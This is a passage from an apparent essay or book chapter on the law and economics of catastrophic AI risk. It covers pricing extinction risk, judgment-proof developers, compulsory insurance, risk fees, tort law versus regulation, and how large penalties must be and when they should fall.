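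A loss may be incompensable even when a small risk of it can be compensated. The worker with the $15,000 risk would accept money for one extra chance in a hundred of dying, but would refuse any sum for certain death. At some probability in between, the risk itself becomes incompensable, meaning that a reasonable person would not take it for any payment. Cooter says that people who impose such a high risk on others usually do so on purpose or through gross negligence, and that punishment is then appropriate.

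This distinction leaves a gap in the argument about AI. A developer imposes a risk of catastrophe, and a small enough risk may still have a price even if no payment can make good the catastrophe itself.

### Ayal's objections

In *Can We Compensate for Incompensable Harms?*, a reply in the same law review, Ayal admires Cooter's move from harm to risk but doubts that it solves the problem.

Part of his criticism is that Cooter infers the value of a risk from what people spend to reduce it, although people judge small risks badly. A 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 and a 50 percent chance of losing $2,000 have the same expected loss of $1,000, and someone who dislikes risk should pay more to remove the first. In experiments, people tend to treat the second as more real. More people buy home insurance after a widely reported earthquake, although their houses are no more likely to collapse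 than before. Most people err in the same direction, so averaging over a large sample does not remove the errors.

Cooter has a partial defence. His standard is a reasonable person, who does not make such mistakes, and he wants courts to examine average behaviour critically before relying on it. Courts can do this for road accidents, where statistics can show how far people's fears depart from the actual risk. No such statistics exist for an AI catastrophe, so a court would struggle to tell a mistaken fear from a sound one.

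Ayal also points out that a court cannot use the Hand rule to find both the damages and the reasonable precautions, because one equation cannot fix two unknowns. If the court uses the rule to find the damages, it must rely on its own judgement of what precautions were reasonable. This would be a serious problem for AI, since Weil rejected a negligence rule on the grounds that no established practice can make the most advanced systems safe.

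A court could avoid the circle by taking the two numbers from different activities. If spending on seat belts implies a value of $1 million per life, the court could use that figure to decide what an AI developer owes, and require every precaution that costs less than $1 million for each life it is expected to save. Cooter made a similar argument for consistency in 1999. He cited Viscusi's finding that federal regulations cost from $100,000 to $72 billion for each life saved, and argued that liability of $1 million per death would give makers of space heaters and formaldehyde the same incentive. Applying the seat belt figure to AI assumes that a death in a global catastrophe counts the same as a death on the road.

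Ayal's deeper objection starts from two kinds of preference that Cooter treats as much the same. Someone with incomplete preferences cannot say whether he would rather have the money or avoid the loss. Lexical preferences rank one good above any amount of the other, as a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B. Ayal thinks most parents have lexical preferences, and that an offer of money for their child's life offends them because the child is worth more to them than any sum, not because they find the choice difficult.

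This matters when Cooter turns from losses to risks. A person who cannot compare money with death may still be able to compare it with a small chance of death. But Ayal sees no reason why someone who puts his child's life ahead of any amount of money would accept money for putting that life at risk, and concludes that the risk may be as incommensurable as the loss.

A parent with strictly lexical preferences would give up everything he owned to reduce a child's risk of death from two in a million to one in a million, yet real parents drive their children across town to save $20 on shoes. Ayal replies that people in an imperfect world often have to make financial decisions about things that have no money equivalent, and that these decisions prove nothing about morality. He is right that the shoe example proves less than Cooter needs. It shows that parents will accept a small risk to their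 child to save the family money, but not that a stranger may impose the same risk on the child as long as he pays compensation.

This moral question may not matter for deterrence, however. In *Instrumental Theories of Compensation*, from the same symposium, Craswell argues that economists ask which level of damages would have the best consequences if courts awarded it for every death, and need not ask what a life is worth. On this view, a $1 million award need not compensate anybody, as long as it makes a bottling company spend the right amount on checking for bottles that might explode.

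Craswell's point weakens the second step of the argument about AI. A payment that does not compensate for a loss can still make companies careful if they expect to pay it. Someone who thinks prices are wrong for such losses needs a further reason, such as a right not to be put in danger without consent, or evidence that companies would not pay.

### A bill for eight billion lives

If each life is valued at $1 million, the deaths of all eight billion people would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of about $126 trillion for 2026, so that loss equals about 63 years of output at that level.

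Cooter chose $1 million only to illustrate his formula. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses $10 million per life, which is roughly what US agencies assume when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Using this value and assumptions about how well the spending would work, Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of national output a year on reducing the risk would be worthwhile in most of the cases he considers. In his baseline case, the best share is 15.8 percent.

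The table below shows what a developer would owe in advance for adding various amounts of extinction risk. Each figure is the added probability of extinction multiplied by eight billion lives and by one of the two values of life.

| Added risk of extinction | At $1 million a life | At $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $8 billion | $80 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $800 billion | $8 trillion |
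| 1 in 100 | $80 trillion | $800 trillion |

A very rich company could pay $8 billion for a one-in-a-million risk, although it could never pay $8 quadrillion for the loss itself. But the charge is accurate only if the estimate of the risk is accurate. An official who mistook a one-in-10,000 risk for a one-in-a-million risk would charge a hundredth of the right amount.

The right-hand column probably overstates what people now alive would pay for their own safety, because it applies an American value to everyone. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, notes that estimates for Europe are about half as large, and most of the world is poorer than Europe. Using lower values for poorer people would make it cheaper to put their lives at risk, which many would find unjust. Cooter prefers fairly uniform damages.

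In another respect both columns are too low, because they leave out future generations. The formula starts from what living people spend to protect themselves and their families, so it counts nothing for people who do not yet exist. Jones leaves them out of his baseline too, and shows that giving their welfare any weight would raise the best level of spending. Some philosophers think trillions of people may live in the future. Counting even one trillion of them at $1 million each would make the bill more than 100 times larger. The bill also omits what is lost when everyone dies together, including languages, sciences and works of art that would outlive any one person.

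### Does the risk of extinction have a price?

All these sums depend on the assumption that people would accept some amount of money for a small risk of extinction. Cooter briefly considers whether some risks cannot be compensated even when their probability is very low. Some people would apparently accept no payment for even a tiny chance that their soul will go to Hell. He adds that perhaps no amount of money would make the risk of a war that destroys humanity acceptable either. He does not develop the point, because nobody brings a tort suit over such a risk.

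An AI system that destroyed humanity would cause the same loss as that war, so if Cooter is right about the war, the same should hold for AI. But catastrophic AI risk also covers much smaller disasters. Suppose an AI system creates a 1 percent chance of a biological attack that kills 100,000 of the 340 million people in the United States. The average American's chance of dying in it is 1 in 340,000, thousands of times smaller than the risk Cooter's worker would run for $15,000. That many deaths would be an incompensable loss, but the risk of them could have a price for each person exposed.

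Extinction may be different from the risk of death that a soldier or firefighter accepts, because he can hope that his children and his country will carry on if he dies. After extinction neither would remain, and he would have no heirs to inherit the money he received beforehand.

Governments, however, do not act as if preventing extinction were worth any amount of money. Chevalier examines American spending on defence against asteroids, which could also end civilisation. She assumes that this spending has halved the risk, reducing the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 12 in a million. On that assumption, roughly $3 billion saved about 4,000 expected lives, at around $0.75 million each, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model. Yet in a 2023 survey, 60 percent of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority.

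But low spending is weak evidence of what a reasonable person would accept. Chevalier suggests that people may find it hard to grasp very small probabilities and countries may hope others will pay. Ayal's complaint about misjudged risks is especially relevant here.

A strict refusal to put any price on extinction is also hard to follow in practice. It would require people to give up any convenience that raised the risk by even one in a trillion. A more moderate view is that the risk can be priced while it is very small, but becomes incompensable at a much lower probability than the risk of a single death does. Cooter's account allows for this view because he does not say where the border lies.

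The probability therefore matters a great deal. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Many people would not accept a risk that high for any sum. But the estimate is for AI as a whole, and one company's decision to train one more model adds only part of that risk.

Even someone who would accept no amount of money for the risk might accept it in return for something else. Cooter notes that in political philosopher John Rawls's theory, no gain in wealth can justify restricting a basic liberty, but a gain in another liberty can. Similarly, the chance to save lives may justify a risk to lives that money could not. If AI led to cures for common cancers, people would weigh one risk of death against another, and Jones reports from his earlier work that relatively large risks from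 AI can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. A person could therefore believe that no sum of money justifies any risk of extinction and still choose not to forbid the research.

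## Damages too large to pay

Damages can make a company careful even if they compensate nobody, but only if the company expects to pay them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and companies that cannot pay in full for the harm they might cause. A man with $30,000 treats an accident with a liability of $100,000 like one with a liability of $30,000, because either would take everything he owns.

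His expected liability is therefore

p × min(A, H)

where p is the probability of the harm, H is its size, A is his assets, and min(A, H) is the smaller of the two. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds the cost of care, x, and writes the probability as p(x) because it depends on that care. Society does best when x + p(x) × H is as low as possible. The injurer instead minimises x + p(x) × min(A, H), so he takes too little care whenever his assets are smaller than the harm.

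An injurer who cannot pay for all the harm he might cause also takes up dangerous activities too often. Shavell's example is an electric company with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of harm, but the company can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that society would be better off without.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence from studies of environmental liability that this happens in practice. It also cites Judson Boomhower's study of drilling companies, which found that compulsory insurance can help.

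### A $30 billion safeguard

Suppose a new AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that does $20 trillion of harm, and its developer has $1 trillion in assets. A safeguard that costs $30 billion would cut the chance to 0.1 percent. The expected harm would fall from $200 billion to $20 billion, so the safeguard is worth $180 billion to society, six times what it costs. But the developer's expected liability would fall only from $10 billion to $1 billion. It would spend $30 billion to save $9 billion, so it doesn't buy the safeguard.

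The table shows what the safeguard saves when one feature of the example changes.

| Case | Saving in expected harm | Saving in expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $180 billion | $9 billion |
| Harm is $200 trillion | $1,800 billion | $9 billion |
| Assets are $10 trillion | $180 billion | $90 billion |
| Both probabilities are ten times smaller | $18 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Safeguard shrinks the harm to $2 trillion and leaves the chance at 1 percent | $180 billion | $0 |

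A tenfold increase in the harm makes the safeguard ten times more valuable to society but no more valuable to the developer. Damages still give the developer some reason to reduce the risk. It would pay up to $9 billion for the same reduction, because it treats a $20 trillion disaster as a $1 trillion one. Some precautions may be cheap enough for the developer to buy. For example, it would pay $50 million for extra testing that cut the chance of disaster by 0.01 percentage points, because the testing would save it $100 million in expected liability.

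Liability gives a developer no financial reason at all to take precautions that make a disaster smaller but no less likely, if the remaining harm would still exceed its assets. An emergency shutdown system that limited the harm to $2 trillion would save society as much as the original safeguard, but a developer with $1 trillion would go bankrupt with or without it.

A negligence rule helps a little. A developer with the safeguard has taken due care and owes nothing, so the safeguard saves it the full $10 billion. The developer would therefore buy a safeguard costing $9.5 billion under negligence but not under strict liability. Shavell proves that this advantage of negligence holds generally. But the $10 billion saving is still far less than $30 billion. Negligence is a sanction in Cooter's sense, so a shortage of assets can defeat a monetary sanction as well as a price.

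The developer would buy the $30 billion safeguard under strict liability if it had at least $3.3 trillion to lose. One way to put more assets at risk is to make others liable too, such as a parent company or large shareholders. Shavell expects this to reduce risk to the extent that these parties have assets of their own and can control what the injurer does. A cloud computing company that owns a third of an AI developer might meet both conditions, but a pension fund with a few thousand shares could not make the developer install a safeguard.

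The example also shows why a developer may release a system it should abandon. Suppose the system would earn $40 billion, which is also its whole benefit to society. Even with the safeguard, the system would cost society $50 billion ($30 billion for the safeguard and $20 billion in remaining expected harm). The developer releases it without the safeguard because its own expected cost is only $10 billion.

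### What would be left to pay with

Assets of $1 trillion are now a plausible assumption. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day on the stock market, in November 2026. According to Fortune, the shares had risen by 4 December to about 45 percent above their offer price, which implies a value of roughly $2.2 trillion. If Anthropic could lose all of that, the safeguard would save it about $20 billion in expected liability, which is still less than the safeguard costs.

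But market value is a poor guide to what a company can pay. It is what investors will pay for a share of future profits, and most of it is not money the company holds. Anthropic's flotation sold about $81 billion of shares. To pay a much larger award, a company would have to borrow or sell new shares just after a disaster that had driven away its customers and perhaps led governments to shut down its models, when few investors would want to buy.

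Suppose the disaster wipes out 80 percent of the value of a $1.75 trillion company before any court hears a case. The company can then pay at most $350 billion in damages, so victims who have lost $20 trillion recover less than 2 percent of it. The owners still lose everything, as they would have if the shares had held their value until the trial, so the safeguard is still worth about $16 billion to them. About $13 billion of this comes from the fall in the share price, which would hurt them even if nobody were legally liable, and only about $3 billion comes from the damages.

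The largest companies could pay for smaller disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, published in December 2025, considers a loss of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, it finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay that much. Many start-ups, including Mistral and Cohere, plausibly could not. OpenAI was a doubtful case because it was losing billions of dollars a year, and its investors might have responded to a disaster either by putting in more money or by rushing to sell. Investors then valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, but its value has since risen about thirtyfold, so $20 billion is now around 1 percent of it.

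Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and had previously treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem. He was surprised to conclude that other problems matter more: companies are racing for market share, the benefits of safety research go partly to rivals who did not pay for it, and founders tend to be overconfident. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

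Trout's thought experiment appeals to intuition, and his $20 billion is a thousandth of the harm in the safeguard example. A company can easily be able to pay $20 billion and still be judgment-proof against the larger harm. But Trout gives a good reason not to blame too much on a shortage of assets. If a safeguard takes six months to install and a rival is three months behind, a company may skip it to keep its lead, even when the safeguard would reduce its liability by more than it costs.

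### How likely developers think a disaster is

A developer's calculation also depends on the probability of harm, which the developer estimates itself. Trout cites a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", without giving a probability.

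A developer that expected its next system to be that dangerous would buy the safeguard, because cutting a 10 percent risk to 1 percent would save a company with $1 trillion about $90 billion in expected liability. But Amodei's estimate concerned advanced AI in general, and a company pays damages only for disasters that courts trace to its own systems. When Anthropic assessed its own models in 2026, it judged the catastrophic risk from misalignment to be low. The two estimates can both be right, but the lower one is relevant to deciding whether to buy a safeguard for a particular model.

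A developer can also underestimate the risk. If it believes the risk is a tenth of its true size, it expects the safeguard to save it only $0.9 billion. Even a developer that could pay the whole $20 trillion would then expect to save only $18 billion in damages, and would refuse to spend $30 billion on the safeguard. If the law requires the safeguard, a developer that fears the penalty for leaving it out will comply, whatever it thinks about the chance of disaster.

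Competition makes low estimates more dangerous. Suppose ten companies honestly assess the risk of the same kind of system, and some estimates are too high and others too low. The company most willing to release the system has probably underestimated the risk. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the object's value. Trout expects both this effect and overconfidence to be common among AI developers.

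### Charging for the risk before the harm

Damages fail in the safeguard example because they come due after the disaster, when the developer cannot pay them. The strongest alternative to a prohibition is to charge for the risk in advance. The fair charge is $200 billion without the safeguard and $20 billion with it. A developer with $1 trillion can afford either charge, but spending $30 billion on the safeguard lowers the charge by $180 billion, so it has a reason to install the safeguard without a prohibition.

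Compulsory insurance is the most familiar way to do this. Companies that cannot pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to insure voluntarily. If the man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would never have borne himself. In another example, from Shavell, a person with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm, so his expected liability is only $1,000. If the law requires him to buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000. A precaution that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save him $100 in expected liability without insurance, and $500 in premiums with it.

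This works only if the insurer can tell how careful its customer is. If the AI developer must insure the full $20 trillion but no insurer can tell whether the safeguard works, the premium is the same with or without it. Since the insurer would pay for any disaster, the developer loses even its original $9 billion incentive to buy the safeguard. Shavell proves that an injurer with full compulsory cover takes no care if the insurer cannot observe it, assuming that the injurer cares only about money.

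Nuclear insurers deal with this problem by inspecting power plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers and adjusts each plant's premium to the results of its inspections. AI is harder to inspect because it changes quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so records of past claims soon become out of date. They suggest that insurers base premiums partly on tests of a system's performance. Such tests can reveal common faults, but a system that passes hundreds of them may still have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster.

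The size of the loss is a second difficulty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers (the money they hold beyond what they owe) at about $1.1 trillion. A $20 trillion claim, about 18 times that surplus, would bankrupt them all. An insurer can therefore be judgment-proof too, and if it promised to cover $20 trillion, it would have no reason to worry about the part it could never pay.

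Insurers will offer far less. If the developer had to carry $20 billion of cover in addition to its own $1 trillion in assets, the safeguard would lower its premium by only $180 million, which is tiny compared with the $30 billion cost. For a start-up with $1 billion in assets, the same cover would raise the safeguard's savings in premiums and expected liability from $9 million to $189 million. Compulsory insurance can therefore bring small companies' incentives closer to those of large ones, but it cannot make either pay for the largest disasters.

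*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the classic conditions for insuring a risk, most of which go back to the economist Baruch Berliner. Among other things, insurers must be able to assess the loss, the largest possible loss must have a limit, and both sides must accept the premium. A catastrophe that has never happened and could kill everyone fails the first two conditions. Insurers also have a poor record with dangers they have not imagined. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they withdrew so much terrorism cover that the US government had to intervene.

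Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and a developer could not get this cover from an insurer it alone owned. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so he wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and would profit from safety research that helped all of them. Trout and colleagues also suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. For the worst cases, they think governments may have to provide support.

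American nuclear law combines private and public cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurance pays about the first $500 million after an accident, the nuclear industry pays up to about $15.8 billion more, and the government deals with the rest. Trout (2024) considers this a successful precedent for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, though he does not claim that insurance can fully replace regulation.

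The public normally charges nothing for its part of such an arrangement. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the state charge AI developers a risk-based premium and return the money to the industry to pay for safety research. The paper acknowledges that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks. The premium would still deter developers from taking risks, because they would have to pay it whether or not anyone could ever collect on the policy. It would therefore work as a tax on risk even for a disaster that leaves no survivors, where ordinary insurance would fail.

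Smaller catastrophes raise a question of fairness, because the state would have to honour its promise. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) asks what justifies using public money to underwrite private AI risks when the public benefit is less clear than for vaccines or clean energy. She adds that an AI disaster could exceed any single state's capacity and do much of its damage abroad. A government setting a premium on its own might then leave out the harm to most of the victims.

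A plain fee on risk requires no promise to pay damages, but an official still has to work out the amount. In the example, the developer buys the safeguard as long as the official's estimate of the harm is at least a sixth of the true figure. Below that, the safeguard saves the developer less in fees than its $30 billion cost. A regulator relying on the same estimate would also fail to require the safeguard, because its benefits would no longer appear to exceed its cost. Weil argues more generally that every policy for reducing AI risk, including regulation, rests at least implicitly on an estimate of how large the risk is.

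The two policies differ when officials overestimate the harm. If their estimate is ten times too high, the regulator still requires the same $30 billion safeguard, but the fee for a system with that safeguard rises from $20 billion to $200 billion. That might end a project worth $100 billion to society. The fee works better when officials do not know which safeguards exist, since a developer can look for a cheaper one and pay less. But officials must then be able to measure how much the new safeguard reduces the risk. Weil doubts that they can, which is why he prefers liability to a tax.

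A cruder fee, such as a fixed charge for every system above a certain size, requires much less information. It would discourage some projects without making the rest safer, but that may still be useful if competition is causing companies to release too many systems too quickly. A safety rule has the opposite weakness, as Shavell notes, because a company that follows it pays nothing for the remaining danger. In the example, a law could require the safeguard and also charge $20 billion for the remaining risk, so the developer would release the system only if it was worth the full $50 billion.

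### Should liability be at the centre of AI policy?

Legal scholars disagree about how much these limits matter. In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil says most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes that could not feasibly be compensated. He still thinks lawsuits should be the main way of governing AI.

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (May 2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued for relying mainly on safety rules that apply before any harm happens and giving tort law the smaller role of filling the gaps. They see strengths in tort law. Courts can judge each case on its facts after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to keep updating its rules as the technology changes. An industry may also find it harder to influence courts in many states than a single agency. Their main objection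 is that damages cannot give a company enough reason to avoid harms that would cost more than the company is worth. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider full liability unfair, and a victim may never learn that an AI system was involved.

Weil replied that August. He agreed that existing tort law deters very large harms too weakly, but thought lawmakers could fix this by allowing punitive damages for near misses and requiring more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. He thinks regulators understand the most advanced systems less well than the companies that build them do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. Where a rule is clearly worth its cost, he thinks developers would probably follow the same practice without it if they expected to be liable.

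The safeguard example contradicts this last claim, because a developer that is fully liable in law still leaves out a safeguard worth six times its cost. Weil's argument therefore depends on whether his repairs would work. His insurance requirement also comes close to a prohibition, since a developer would not be allowed to deploy its system unless it found affordable insurance or raised enough capital to cover itself. Weil accepts that this is partly regulation. If insurers refuse to cover the largest losses, the requirement must either leave those losses out or stop even careful developers.

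He rejects the Price-Anderson Act as a model because it limits what nuclear companies owe and leaves the public to bear the rest. He says this may be tolerable for nuclear power because engineers know how to run a plant safely. No one yet knows how to do the same for AI, so he wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. This is a good objection to capping liability, but removing the cap would make little difference to a company that would go bankrupt long before reaching it.

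Weil also concedes that liability has limits. American courts may be unable to collect from foreign developers. Courts are also unlikely to hold a company responsible if it publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and the added pressure leads another company to release something dangerous. He accepts that some direct regulation of openly published models may be needed, as well as public money for safety research.

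Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), raises a different objection, which applies even to companies that can pay. He defends negligence as the best basis for lawsuits over AI, but warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers. Suppose a company suspects that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If it tests the model thoroughly, a bad result could become evidence against it in court, whereas skipping the test may make it harder for a victim to prove what the company should have known. Because society depends on developers to discover most of the risks, Ramakrishnan considers liability on its own "in certain respects perverse".

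Insurers could ask for test results before offering cover, but a company that feared a higher premium would still have a reason not to look for further problems. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to ensure developers investigate properly. A duty to test would need a sanction to enforce it, but it would leave companies free to build any system they had examined.

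## How large a sanction must be, and when it must fall

Some companies will install a safeguard simply because the law requires it. The rest will compare the penalty for leaving it out with what they would gain. Lawmakers therefore must decide how large the penalty should be, and whether to impose it when a company breaks the rule or only when somebody suffers harm.

### Loss and gain as measures

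The factory owner who tips waste into the river at night saves $15,000 a load. Suppose each load kills $200,000 worth of fish. If lawmakers want the owner to weigh the harm against the saving, they must charge about $200,000 a load. If officials estimate the damage at only $10,000 and charge that, the owner will keep tipping. But if lawmakers want the tipping to stop, and inspectors catch every load, any penalty above $15,000 is enough. That figure would be the same if the fish were worth $2 million, or if nobody knew what they were worth.

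Cooter set out this contrast in 1999. He used "liability right" to mean permission to do something harmful as long as one pays for the damage. In his earlier terms, a liability right is a price.

| | Liability right | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Aim of the law | Make the injurer bear the harm | Deter the act |
| What the injurer must pay | Enough to compensate the victim perfectly | More than enough to take away the injurer's gain |

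Taking away the injurer's gain is called disgorgement. Perfect disgorgement leaves him no better off than if he had obeyed. For the factory owner, that is $15,000 a load. If he expects to pay even slightly more, he is better off obeying.

A sanction that is certain to be imposed only has to exceed what the violator gains, so it can be set even for losses that no payment can make good. A builder who saves $2,000 by leaving a guard rail off a scaffold will fit the rail if he is sure to be fined $3,000 otherwise, and no court has to decide what a worker's life is worth.

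Lawmakers should forbid an act only if it does more harm than good, so they still need to know which is larger, but not by how much. In the previous section's example, a $30 billion safeguard prevented $180 billion of expected harm. A law requiring the safeguard would be justified even if the true harm were only a fifth of that estimate.

### The chance of being punished

Cooter's table assumes that the law catches every offender. If some escape, disgorgement is too small a penalty. A developer that saves $30 billion by leaving out the safeguard still has an expected gain of $15 billion if there is an even chance it will have to hand the money back.

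Let G be the gain from breaking the rule, S the size of the sanction, and q the probability that the offender actually bears it. Breaking the rule is worth G − qS to the offender, and obeying it is worth nothing extra. The offender therefore obeys if qS is larger than G, or

S > G / q

The table applies this to the safeguard, assuming that the developer has $1 trillion in assets and faces no other liability. Under these assumptions, the developer gains the full $30 billion by leaving out the safeguard.

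| Chance of paying the fine | The fine must exceed | Share of the developer's assets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $30 billion | 3 percent |
| 50 percent | $60 billion | 6 percent |
| 10 percent | $300 billion | 30 percent |
| 3 percent | $1 trillion | 100 percent |
| 2 percent | $1.5 trillion | 150 percent |

A developer with $1 trillion in assets could pay slightly more than $60 billion, especially since a fine for leaving out a safeguard would normally come before any disaster. But if the chance of punishment were 2 percent, no fine it could pay would be large enough.

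Forbidding an act does not by itself require prison. A fine can enforce the rule if the authorities catch enough offenders, and lawmakers can influence how many they catch. If more inspectors raised the chance of punishment from 2 percent to 10 percent, the necessary fine would fall by $1.2 trillion. Becker's work suggests that the state could instead save money by employing fewer inspectors and imposing larger fines on the offenders it catches, but this stops working once the fine exceeds what the offender owns.

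Cooter's "rule of the reciprocal" makes a similar correction to damages. In his example, a careless act does $10,000 of harm, taking proper care costs $6,000, and courts hold only half of injurers liable. An injurer expects to pay $5,000, so he saves $1,000 by being careless. Doubling the damages to $20,000 restores his reason to take care. If the only aim is to deter him, damages above $12,000 would be enough.

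Cooter would not increase the damages for an accident like the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, because the whole world was sure to know about it and the company could not expect to escape liability. An AI catastrophe would probably be just as visible, though tracing it to one company might be harder. But only a few employees may know that a safeguard is missing from a system that has not yet failed. Detection is therefore a greater problem for a penalty on the dangerous act than for a penalty on the disaster.

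Polinsky and Shavell (1998) point out in *Public Enforcement of Law* that punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence. Suppose the authorities punish half the developers that leave out the safeguard, but also wrongly punish a tenth of those that install it. Installing the safeguard then lowers a developer's chance of being fined by 40 percentage points instead of 50, so the fine must exceed $75 billion instead of $60 billion.

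### Penalties based on harm and on gain

Some economists think that even illegal acts should carry a penalty based on the harm. Landes, in *Optimal Sanctions for Antitrust Violations*, makes this case for cartels, groups of firms that agree to raise prices. In his example, a cartel overcharges its customers by $100, and they lose another $50 because they buy less at the higher price. If the cartel also saves $51 in production costs, its members gain $151 and everyone else loses $150, so society is $1 better off.

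Landes wants a fine of $150, which equals the harm to others. A cartel that saves $51 would pay it and go ahead, while one that saves $49 would not form. A fine large enough to wipe out every cartel's gain would stop both. When the courts do not convict every offender, he adds the cost of enforcement to the harm and divides the total by the probability of conviction. With a one-in-three chance of conviction and enforcement costs of $10 a case, the fine is $160 ÷ ⅓, or $480.

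In *Sentencing Antitrust Offenders*, Dau-Schmidt objects that such models count a benefit to the offender that society does not value. The objection is strong for theft, since few people would count a thief's enjoyment of a stolen car in his favour. It is weaker for a cartel's lower production costs, which free labour and materials for other uses.

The older tradition in the economics of punishment based the sanction on the offender's gain. Hylton (2018), in *Whom Should We Punish, and How?*, traces this approach to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, who wanted punishment to remove the criminal's prospect of profit. In 1968, Becker based the sanction on harm instead, partly because criminal law had by then spread to many ordinary business practices. Hylton thinks each measure suits different conduct. Railways cause accidents, but society wants trains to run, so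 a railway should pay for the harm and continue if it can still make a profit. Robbery usually has no social value, and someone who wants a car can offer to buy it, so the law should remove the whole gain from stealing one.

In *The Theory of Penalties and the Economics of Criminal Law*, Hylton (2005) argues that penalties should deter completely whenever bargaining over a right costs less than enforcing it. This rule fits AI poorly because no developer could bargain with everyone its system might harm. A better reason to forbid some AI risks is that their costs to society outweigh their benefits.

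Building an AI system, like running a railway, may bring large benefits along with the danger, but leaving out a safeguard worth six times its cost makes society worse off every time. A penalty based on gain therefore suits the missing safeguard much better than it suits AI development as a whole. If lawmakers imposed that penalty on the development of every powerful system, they would stop useful projects along with harmful ones, which Landes wants to avoid in the case of cartels.

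When the harm is larger than the gain, a penalty based on either will deter. If the safeguard costs $30 billion and the chance of punishment is 50 percent, any fine above $60 billion is enough, while a fine based on the expected harm of $180 billion would be $360 billion. Polinsky and Shavell (1994), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, favour the higher figure because officials make mistakes. Suppose lawmakers think the safeguard costs $25 billion and set the fine at $55 billion. The developer expects to pay $27.5 billion, so it leaves out the safeguard and exposes other people to $180 billion of extra expected harm. If lawmakers instead based the fine on harm and underestimated the harm by the same one-sixth, the fine would be $300 billion and the developer would still comply.

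The claim that a sanction need only exceed the gain is therefore correct but risky to apply literally. Lawmakers should treat G/q as a minimum and set the penalty well above it. A high penalty gives a company no reason to abandon useful work if the company can avoid it by obeying a clear rule. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a $700 precaution prevents $1,000 of harm, and the authorities catch a quarter of offenders. Any fine above $2,800 makes people take the precaution, and raising it to $4,000 or more changes nothing for those who comply.

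Very high penalties cause problems when the law works less neatly than this. If courts sometimes punish careful companies by mistake, companies will spend too much on avoiding the appearance of fault. Hylton adds that severe penalties make bribery more tempting, because an official who can threaten someone with ruin can demand a large payment for not enforcing the law. Equal penalties for small and large offences also remove the reason to stop at the small one. If the penalty for a late safety report were the same as for a missing safeguard, a developer that had already missed the deadline would lose nothing more by leaving out the safeguard too.

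### Before the act, after the act or after the harm

The law can intervene at different times as well as with different amounts. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified legal methods by the kind of sanction, the stage at which the law acts and who enforces it. He developed the analysis further in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), which distinguishes three stages:

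- **Prevention** stops the act itself. A town can fence off a reservoir so that nobody pollutes it, or a regulator can refuse to let a nuclear plant open.
- **Act-based penalties** fall on dangerous conduct whether or not harm follows. An inspector fines a hotel that has no sprinklers, even if it has never had a fire.
- **Harm-based penalties** fall only after somebody has suffered harm. Damages for a car accident are the usual example.

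Waiting for harm before imposing a sanction has advantages. If officials do not know how dangerous it is to leave a live wire exposed, an injury gives them evidence. Waiting also reduces the number of cases. Shavell guesses that courts would face at least a thousand times as many if they had to judge all careless behaviour that might lead to an accident.

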